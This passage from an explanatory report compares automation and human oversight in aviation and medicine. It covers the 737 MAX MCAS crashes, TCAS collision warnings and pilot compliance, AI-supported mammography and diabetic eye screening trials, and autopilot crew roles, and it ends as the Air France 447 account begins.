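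Counting the crash would raise the fourth-generation rate by less than 0.01 per million. The crash has little bearing on the loss-of-control claim because envelope protection cannot replace lost thrust.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation because its pilots still move the main control surfaces through cables and hydraulics, but the aircraft also had software that could override the pilots. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and mounted them higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column feel too light as the aircraft neared a stall, even though certification rules require the pilot's pull to get steadily heavier at that point.

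Boeing's remedy was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. If a sensor indicated a high angle of attack while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first intended it for rare high-speed manoeuvres. That version activated only when both the load factor and the angle of attack were high, and it moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6°. During development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the load-factor condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5°.

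The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches and could add another 2.5° of nose-down trim. Pulling the column back, which stops other automatic nose-down trim on a 737, did not stop MCAS.

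Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that a fault would look like a runaway stabilizer, and pilots had already memorized how to handle that by switching off the stabilizer's electric motor and turning a wheel by hand. Its safety analysis assumed that they would react within about four seconds. An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because the software enabled it only on planes with an optional display.

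On October 29, 2018, Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than twenty times before handing control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections did not fully counter MCAS. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A day earlier, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the stabilizer motor, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and completed the flight.

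Boeing then told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA ordered them to add the runaway-stabilizer procedure to the flight manual as the response to this fault. On March 10, 2019, the reading from the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines 302 jumped to about 75° soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The pilots did switch off the motor, but the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too stiff to turn. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. American and French investigators objected that the Ethiopian report did not adequately cover how the crew had managed the flight. The criticism is fair, but Boeing had relied on a procedure that could fail at a speed the aircraft easily reached.

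The MAX had made roughly 500,000 flights by then, so its two crashes give a rate of four fatal accidents per million flights. A rate based on two accidents is very uncertain, but even the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval, about 0.5 per million, is more than three times the third-generation average. Airbus's comparison includes both crashes in that average, which would fall from 0.14 to roughly 0.125 without them.

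The A321 near Bilbao had also pitched down because of a false angle of attack, four years before Lion Air 610. Its crew had more than 30,000 feet in which to solve the problem, while the MAX crews had a few thousand. One bad sensor was enough to trigger MCAS, whereas Airbus's protection needed two to go wrong in this way. The Airbus protection limits what the pilot can command, and on that flight pulling fully back was still enough to level off. MCAS issued its own commands through a surface powerful enough to overwhelm the pilot's pull on the column, and each activation added to the last. MAX pilots had simple cutoff switches, which the A321 crew lacked, but the Lion Air pilots had to work out from a confusing set of warnings that they needed those switches, without knowing that MCAS existed.

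Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. Shutting off is a workable safe default because the MAX flies acceptably without MCAS. The system activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and a pilot can always counter it with the column alone. Pilots must also practise for it in a simulator. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong. By the time European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021, Boeing had agreed to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data.

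## Collision warnings that pilots must act on within seconds

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, automates the three stages that surgeons carry out themselves when using a surgical robot. It gathers information about nearby aircraft, analyses whether one of them is on a collision course, and decides whether to climb or descend. On most airliners the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand and must begin within about five seconds. International rules give the pilot very little freedom to refuse. TCAS II works independently of air traffic control because it is meant for cases where controllers have already failed to keep two aircraft apart.

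### From a radio reply to an order

TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that reply to air traffic control radar. The delay before a reply arrives gives the range, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. The system repeats this about once a second and calculates the closing speed from the change in range. It then divides the range by the closing speed to estimate the time to the closest approach.

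The American scientist John Morrel proposed this calculation in 1956. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains that a time limit works better than a distance limit because a military jet and a light aircraft at the same distance leave a pilot very different amounts of time. Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so they reach a 35-second threshold when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart. At a closing speed of 300 knots, they would reach it at 2.9 nautical miles. The calculation works badly for aircraft that converge slowly, since they can be very close while the calculated time is still long, so the software also applies a minimum distance.

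The first warning, a traffic alert, typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre. The second, a resolution advisory, typically comes at 15 to 35 seconds and may order pilots to climb, descend or level off. The timing of both warnings depends on altitude. The orders are only vertical because TCAS measures altitude well but direction poorly. The bearing on its display can be wrong by as much as 30°.

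The software compares going up with going down and looks for a manoeuvre that gives enough vertical distance, between 300 and 700 feet according to the FAA. If both directions would work, it prefers the one that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the first to detect the threat picks a direction and transmits a restriction, such as not to pass above it. The second must then choose the opposite direction. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. EUROCONTROL points out that "coordination" is a misleading word for this, because each aircraft only announces what it intends to do.

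TCAS does not work without transponders. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil while flying toward each other at the same altitude. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own TCAS went on standby. All 154 people on the Boeing died.

### Two orders at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, according to the German investigators' timeline, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, who did not know about the advisories, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS,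 and the two aircraft collided as they descended, killing 71 people.

A similar accident had nearly happened over Japan in January 2001, when a Boeing 747 descended on a controller's instruction despite an advisory to climb. Late evasive manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft.

The international rules in force in 2002 did not clearly establish whether a TCAS advisory or a controller's instruction took priority. Under the current rules, a pilot must follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once the pilot reports "TCAS RA", the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path. This priority makes sense because the controller may be looking at a radar picture several seconds old and usually learns of the advisory only from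 the pilot. TCAS has also already directed the other aircraft the opposite way, so a crew that uses its own judgement may steer towards the aircraft it wants to avoid, which can be worse than having no TCAS.

Version 7.0 of the software could reverse an advisory that was not working, but not when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as at Überlingen. Version 7.1 detects when one aircraft is not complying and reverses the advisory to the one that is, provided at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach. It also replaced the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed their climb or descent. Europe required version 7.1 on all larger civil aircraft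 only from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

*TCAS RA Survey* describes two incidents from 2011 that show why the rule and the reversal matter. Over Switzerland, an experienced business-jet crew followed a controller's order to descend during a climb advisory and passed an Airbus with separations of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. In the other incident, the crew of a Finnair 757 ignored a climb advisory and kept descending, but the crew of the second aircraft, who had followed their own advisory to descend, received a reversal and climbed.

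### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering over nine million flight hours. The data contained 1,256 initial advisories, about one per 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might go nine years between them. The study kept the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds. Of these, 144 only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, and the study could not assess compliance with them because the radar messages did not contain the limits.

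The study scored the rest in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed 8 or 12 seconds after the advisory. Method B checks whether the vertical speed has changed enough by then, given its initial value.

| | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Weak or no response | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
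| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The scoring method accounts for most of the third of pilots counted as flying towards the danger. The standard pilot model, also used in the TCAS software, allows five seconds to react and then an acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. A pilot in level flight who has to descend at 1,500 feet per minute therefore needs 5 + 3.1 = 8.1 seconds, and just misses the 8-second check even when responding exactly as the model specifies.

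Level-off advisories, which made up 65% of the total, are worse. An aircraft might be climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the advisory is issued, about the average in the cases that Method A scored as opposite. Eight seconds after the advisory, a model pilot has been levelling off for three seconds and is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, which Method A counts as flying in the opposite direction. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed the wrong way since the advisory.

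Method B is the fairer test of direction, but it still shows low compliance. Under either method, at most about a third of pilots complied when told to climb or descend, and under Method B about a quarter did not respond at all. Crews in level flight did worst. Of 38 told to climb or descend, two complied fully and 24 did nothing measurable. That is a small sample, and radar that updates every four seconds can't time a response precisely. The columns also cover different sets of advisories. Many had ended by 12 seconds, and the Method B totals leave out some of the shorter level-off advisories, although a fuller breakdown elsewhere in the study gives almost the same 55% at eight seconds.

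American figures also depend on how compliance is defined. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites a radar study that found pilots complied with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories. The paper describes a much easier test from that line of research, which requires a vertical speed of only 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

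Pilots report far fewer failures. *TCAS RA not followed*, by Blajev and Drozdowski, presents an online survey of 3,800 pilots, which implied that about 11% of advisories were not followed. Among pilots who described what they did instead, 46% made no manoeuvre, 35% responded too weakly and 6% went the opposite way. If those shares apply to the full 11%, pilots responded too weakly to about 4% of all advisories, compared with 31% in the radar data under Method B. Pilots who responded weakly probably thought they had complied. The survey was also voluntary and asked about events up to five years old, so it is better evidence of why pilots ignore advisories than of how often.

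The most common reason, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. This isn't a valid reason under international rules, since the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or may not expect it to manoeuvre. American crews have had more latitude if they definitely have the right aircraft in sight. Pilots also know that many advisories are unnecessary. TCAS has no access to the autopilot's settings, so it can issue an advisory when an aircraft is climbing fast but is due to level off 1,000 feet below another. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

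### A fivefold reduction, mostly from simulation

Blajev and Drozdowski state that TCAS reduces the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about five, but they do not give a derivation. Such estimates come mainly from simulation because collisions are too rare to count. Even nine million flight hours without a collision would, by the 3/*n* rule, only put the rate below about one per three million hours. Analysts use radar data to build a statistical model of dangerous encounters, generate many of them, and run each with and without TCAS, using a model of how pilots respond. They then divide the risk with TCAS by the risk without it to get a risk ratio, which is about 0.2 for a fivefold reduction.

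The answer therefore depends heavily on how the simulated pilot responds. For a fivefold reduction in risk, at most one in five dangerous encounters can end as badly as it would have without TCAS. In the European data, pilots did not respond, or did the opposite, after 27% of climb and descend advisories. Taken at face value, that would limit the reduction to less than fourfold, but most of those encounters were not about to become collisions, and the other aircraft may have manoeuvred. Standard models also apply the same response to every encounter. When Londner and Moss let the probability of a response vary with the situation, they found that standard models may underestimate the risk. TCAS very likely reduces the risk greatly, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as fivefold.

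### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Under the traditional procedure, TCAS decides on the manoeuvre, but the pilot must switch off the autopilot and fly it by hand in a rare and stressful situation. Airbus offers an alternative in which the autopilot, if engaged, flies the manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it. As a reason for this change, it cites EUROCONTROL's finding that crews respond incorrectly to more than 40% of advisories. The change puts the pilot on the loop instead of carrying out the order. If the autopilot is off, the pilot still flies the manoeuvre, with guidance on the display. Automatic ground-collision avoidance goes further because it can take control from a pilot who is flying by hand.

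The standard lets the autopilot start the manoeuvre within three seconds at 0.15 g, four seconds at 0.20 g or five seconds at 0.25 g. From level flight, all three options reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute after about eight seconds, so an earlier start allows a gentler manoeuvre. By September 2021, about a third of Airbus A330s and A320-family aircraft had this autopilot function in operation. After a traffic alert, a separate Airbus function slows the climb or descent as the aircraft nears its assigned level, often early enough to prevent an unnecessary advisory.

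### A table in place of rules

ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II, changes how the software chooses an advisory. TCAS II applies rules that engineers wrote. For ACAS X, developers assigned penalties to events such as a near-collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversed advisory, and combined them with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. They then used an optimization method called dynamic programming to compute the best action for each situation in advance, and stored the results in a large table. In flight, the system estimates the probable positions and speeds of both aircraft about once a second and looks up the best action, which may be to do nothing. It can also use the satellite-based positions that many aircraft broadcast.

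The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, has met international standards since November 2022, and Europe approved it in March 2025. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reports that simulations indicated fewer near mid-air collisions than with TCAS II version 7.1. Fewer unnecessary alerts might also make pilots more willing to obey the rest. But the pilot still has to respond, and as of April 2025 the Airbus autopilot function was not available on aircraft with ACAS Xa. An airline that gave up that function to switch would get better advisories, but its pilots would have to fly them manually, which is less reliable.

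### Below 1,000 feet

On January 29, 2025, a regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter roughly 300 feet above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet's crew had received a traffic alert about 20 seconds earlier, but TCAS could not follow it with a resolution advisory so close to the ground. On a descending aircraft, the system stops issuing orders to descend at about 1,000 feet above the ground and all other resolution advisories at about 900 feet. The spoken traffic alert continues down to about 400 feet.

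The cutoff exists for good reasons. An aircraft told to descend could hit the ground, and an aircraft with its wheels and flaps out for landing may climb poorly. Aircraft near a runway also routinely pass close to each other, so a system that predicts collisions from current speeds would raise many false alarms when the crew is busiest. But suppressing the advisory is safe only if something else keeps the aircraft apart, and near an airport that means the controller, the route design and the pilots' eyesight. ACAS Xa has the same 1,000-foot limit, so it would not have given the jet's crew an advisory either.

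## Algorithms that read medical scans with doctors

Software that reads medical scans mostly gives advice, and the doctor has time to disagree with it, whereas a pilot has only seconds to carry out an order from TCAS II. The software automates analysis, the second of the four stages, by producing a score for the whole scan, marks on suspicious spots, or both. The harm a wrong output does depends largely on what the hospital does next.

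The best evidence comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and colleagues help settle doubtful cases. Only about six in 1,000 women screened are found to have cancer, so radiologists mostly look at normal images. Hospitals can add software to this process in four ways, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | What the software does | If the software misses a cancer |
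|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Marks suspicious spots on an image that a radiologist also reads | The radiologist may still see it |
| Second reader | Replaces one of two radiologists | The other radiologist may still see it |
| Triage | Scores each scan to set how many radiologists read it | One radiologist looks instead of two |
| No doctor | Clears or refers the patient by itself | Nobody looks |

A programme that uses software as a second reader also needs a rule for disagreements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that such programmes detected about as many cancers as before, but the change in recalls (women called back for more tests) ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The extreme results came from studies that counted a scan as positive if either reader flagged it. The British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial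 intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used software only as an extra check. Senior colleagues reviewed any scan that the software flagged after radiologists had cleared it, so the software could add recalls but could not dismiss a cancer that a radiologist had already found.

### Computer-aided detection

In 1998 the FDA approved the first software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, a technique called computer-aided detection (CAD). The software searched for patterns that engineers had specified, such as clusters of bright specks or star-shaped masses. The radiologist first read the image unaided, then displayed the marks and looked again. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for CAD a few years later, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

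In early studies, mostly of old mammograms from women later found to have cancer, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked many tumours that radiologists had overlooked. Large studies of ordinary practice did not show that radiologists found more cancers when they used it. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was nearly identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

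The number of false marks was part of the problem. Suppose the software puts two false marks on each examination and correctly marks four of the five cancers among 1,000 women. The radiologist then has to dismiss 2,000 false marks to benefit from four true ones, and would have found most of those cancers anyway. A radiologist who rejects marks all day will probably reject some true ones too.

Some radiologists may also have relied too much on the marks. Among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without, Lehman's team found lower sensitivity with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29–0.97). A radiologist reassured by an unmarked image can overlook a tumour that the software missed. However, the study did not assign mammograms at random, so harder cases may explain part of the gap.

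CAD did better as a substitute for a second radiologist. In CADET II, an English trial from 2008, one radiologist with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two radiologists without it found 199, although using CAD meant recalling somewhat more patients. But radiologists in the United States usually read alone, and hospitals there had bought CAD to make that single reader more accurate.

### The MASAI trial

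Newer software learns from large collections of scans with known outcomes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe one such product, Transpara, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Its developers used more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 to test Transpara. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but radiologists displayed the marks only after reading the image unaided. This order matters because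 wrong prompts can mislead even experienced radiologists, and regular use of AI may weaken their unaided skill.

Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, call the intended effect a "beneficial bias", meaning that a low score should make radiologists less inclined to recall a healthy woman and a high score should make them search harder. The design therefore tries to benefit from the influence that may have done harm with CAD.

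| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading work fell by 44%, nearly all of it because the design required a second reading only for scans that scored 10. These made up 7.2% of scans, so more than nine in ten needed one reading instead of two. A different threshold would have produced a different saving. Detection rose by 29% (interval 9% to 51%), with almost no change in false positives.

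The radiologists often overrode the software. They were instructed to recall every woman in the group with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group. The software failed to process scans for 342 women, so two radiologists read those scans in the usual way. That is a good safe default as long as the programme still has enough radiologists.

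### What the interval cancers show

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove a benefit, because some of them might never have caused trouble. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. According to Lång and colleagues, about 20–30% of them show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram when researchers look back at it, so not all are a reader's mistake.

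Because the AI group's scans were read far fewer times, the researchers first had to rule out harm. In a *non-inferiority* trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method may be, then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything worse than that. MASAI's limit was 20% more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end, an 18% increase, is below the limit, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. An increase that large would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The limit is a judgement about how many additional interval cancers are acceptable in exchange for less reading, and other people might set it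 lower.

The interval also includes 1, so the trial can't distinguish the reported 12% reduction from no difference. The groups differed by 11 cancers, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 between counts of this size. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* put "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, which is true of the counts but claims more than the trial established. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the researchers report these figures only descriptively.

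The gain in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (*P* = 0.031) but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

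The likely explanation is a mixture of earlier detection and overdiagnosis, meaning the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Earlier detection should lead to fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round. The evidence from the types of cancer is mixed. Most of the additional ones were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Low-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Earlier detection probably accounts for much of the difference, but nobody yet knows how much.

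The trial also took place under favourable conditions. One unit in Malmö did all the reading, with one make of X-ray machine and one version of one product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and the unit let only those with more than two years read scans alone. The results may not carry over to American practice, where one radiologist usually reads each scan and there is no second reading to remove. Performance can also change with the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in MASAI, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

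### Routine use in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of ordinary use, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The 119 radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use Vara's software, and two radiologists still read every scan. The software tagged about 57% of scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they cleared a scan it rated highly suspicious, highlighting the spot and prompting them to look again.

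Radiologists using the software saw this alert on fewer than 1% of scans, 2,233 in all. They changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. Older CAD marked far more normal images, which is probably the most important difference between the two. An alert that is right this often is worth a radiologist's time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans with the alert, compared with 16 on scans tagged normal.

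After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were about the same. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. They switched partly because Vara's viewer at first couldn't zoom all four images together. The researchers had to change their planned analysis, and some of them worked for Vara. Their checks support the adjusted result, but that result is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

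More than half of the additional cancers were *in situ*. The rise in invasive cancers was 7.8%, which chance could explain, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in MASAI. The study had no data on interval cancers.

Its figures also show a possible sign of automation bias. Among scans the software tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in about 155,000 read with AI (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in about 107,000 read without it (0.23 per 1,000). Radiologists who see a "normal" tag may look less carefully. But they may also have switched to the viewer without AI when a scan looked odd despite its tag, which would produce the same pattern.

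### Dropping the last reader

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But those 20 cancers would have gone undetected, along with any that the radiologists had also missed.

A Spanish trial tested a similar arrangement on 31,301 women. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), software cleared the low-risk scans by itself and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman's scan was also read twice without AI, so none of the women depended on the software alone. The AI strategy cut the work by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8% and the strategy failed its non-inferiority test for recalls. Detection and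 recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about level with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, concludes that recalls seem to depend on the triage threshold and how disagreements are handled rather than on the algorithm.

*Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 to issue reports on normal breast scans without a radiologist's review. The German calculation and the Spanish trial both partly support this practice, but neither measured interval cancers, which are the best test of whether leaving a scan unread is safe.

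England is being more cautious. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the start of the EDITH trial in November. The trial will compare AI as second reader, AI triage and the usual two readers among 660,000 women, and at least one person will look at every image, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). Each of about 30 centres will get one of several AI products at random, which should help address a limitation of MASAI, which tested only one product. Imperial College London has reported promising results for AI as second reader on NHS scans from 2015–16, with 9.33 cancers detected per 1,000 women against 7.54 for the first human reader. CAD also did well on old mammograms, so the trial is well worth running to see whether these results hold in current screening.

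Software can also choose who gets another test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women with a normal mammogram but a high AI risk score. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. This is good evidence for scanning the women the software picked, but it doesn't show that the software picks them better than another method would.

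### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy. It often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so patients need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens for the disease without a doctor reading the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software determines whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, and those who test negative return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyze, staff retake them, and refer the patient if that fails. Referral is a safe default because the patient loses little more than the time and cost of an examination.

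In the pivotal study, Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images. Among the 819 patients they could analyse, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%.

The device misses 13% of cases and nobody checks its results, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for the next year's test to catch it, and for many patients the realistic alternative is no examination. The ACCESS trial, which Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to autonomous screening at their diabetes clinic or to a referral for an ordinary eye examination. All of the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. However,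 only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist.

Results elsewhere have been uneven. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google (2020) studied similar software in Thai clinics, where it rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade, often because of the lighting. Some patients whose images were rejected faced a long referral trip they probably didn't need. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven systems on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%, so the pivotal study of one device is weak evidence of how well another will perform.

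The narrow question makes IDx-DR easier to test, but a negative result covers only diabetic retinopathy and the related swelling at the centre of the retina. An eye specialist might also notice glaucoma or a tumour during the same visit. Clinic staff don't have to read the photographs, but they must screen out patients who already have a retinopathy diagnosis or symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, because the device is not meant for them.

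Autonomous software has also shifted some liability from doctors to developers. When software only assists with a mammogram, the radiologist signs the report and is normally liable for it. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted liability for the device's errors when clinics use it as directed. Under a 2019 American Medical Association policy, developers of autonomous systems should do the same and carry insurance. A clinic could still be at fault for testing the wrong patient or losing a referral. But a family doctor usually can't interpret a retinal photograph, so it would make little sense to blame that doctor for missing the software's mistake.

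## Autopilots and insulin pumps that run under supervision

An autopilot or automated insulin pump works as a control loop, often for hours. It repeatedly measures something, compares the measurement with a target and makes a correction, whereas software that reads a scan stops once it has produced a result. The person is on the loop, supervising the machine, and usually has little to do. Supervision is hardest when the machine reaches its limits and the person has to take over.

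### What the autopilot controls

Three systems share the routine flying of an airliner. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold an altitude, heading or rate of climb. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine power to hold a speed or a fixed thrust. The flight management system stores the route, calculates the aircraft's position, and can send targets to the other two.

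Each system does only its own part, so an A321 near Paris in 2012 could lose speed when its autopilot was on but its automatic thrust was off.

Before departure the pilots enter the route and the aircraft's weight, and check each other's entries. In flight they set the altitude air traffic control has cleared them to, lower the flaps and landing gear, and steer around storms. They also choose whether the automation follows the stored route or a heading and speed they have dialled in. A strip on the main display lists the active modes, and pilots have to read it because pressing a button does not guarantee that the intended mode has engaged.

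At any moment one pilot is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring". The pilot flying is responsible for the aircraft's path, whether flying by hand or using the autopilot. The pilot monitoring handles the radio, reads the checklists, watches the instruments and speaks up if the speed or altitude is wrong. The captain can take either role. Long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns sleeping.

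### Air France 447

An Air France A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009, with 228 people aboard. About four hours later the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) is the official account of the crash that followed.

The aircraft measured its speed with three small forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked them and the measured speeds stopped agreeing. The autopilot disconnected, and soon the automatic thrust did too. The flight controls went into alternate law, which removed the firm protection against a stall but kept the stall warning. The engines and wings were working normally. If the pilots had kept roughly the same pitch and thrust, the aircraft would have flown on safely until the probes cleared, which took about a minute.

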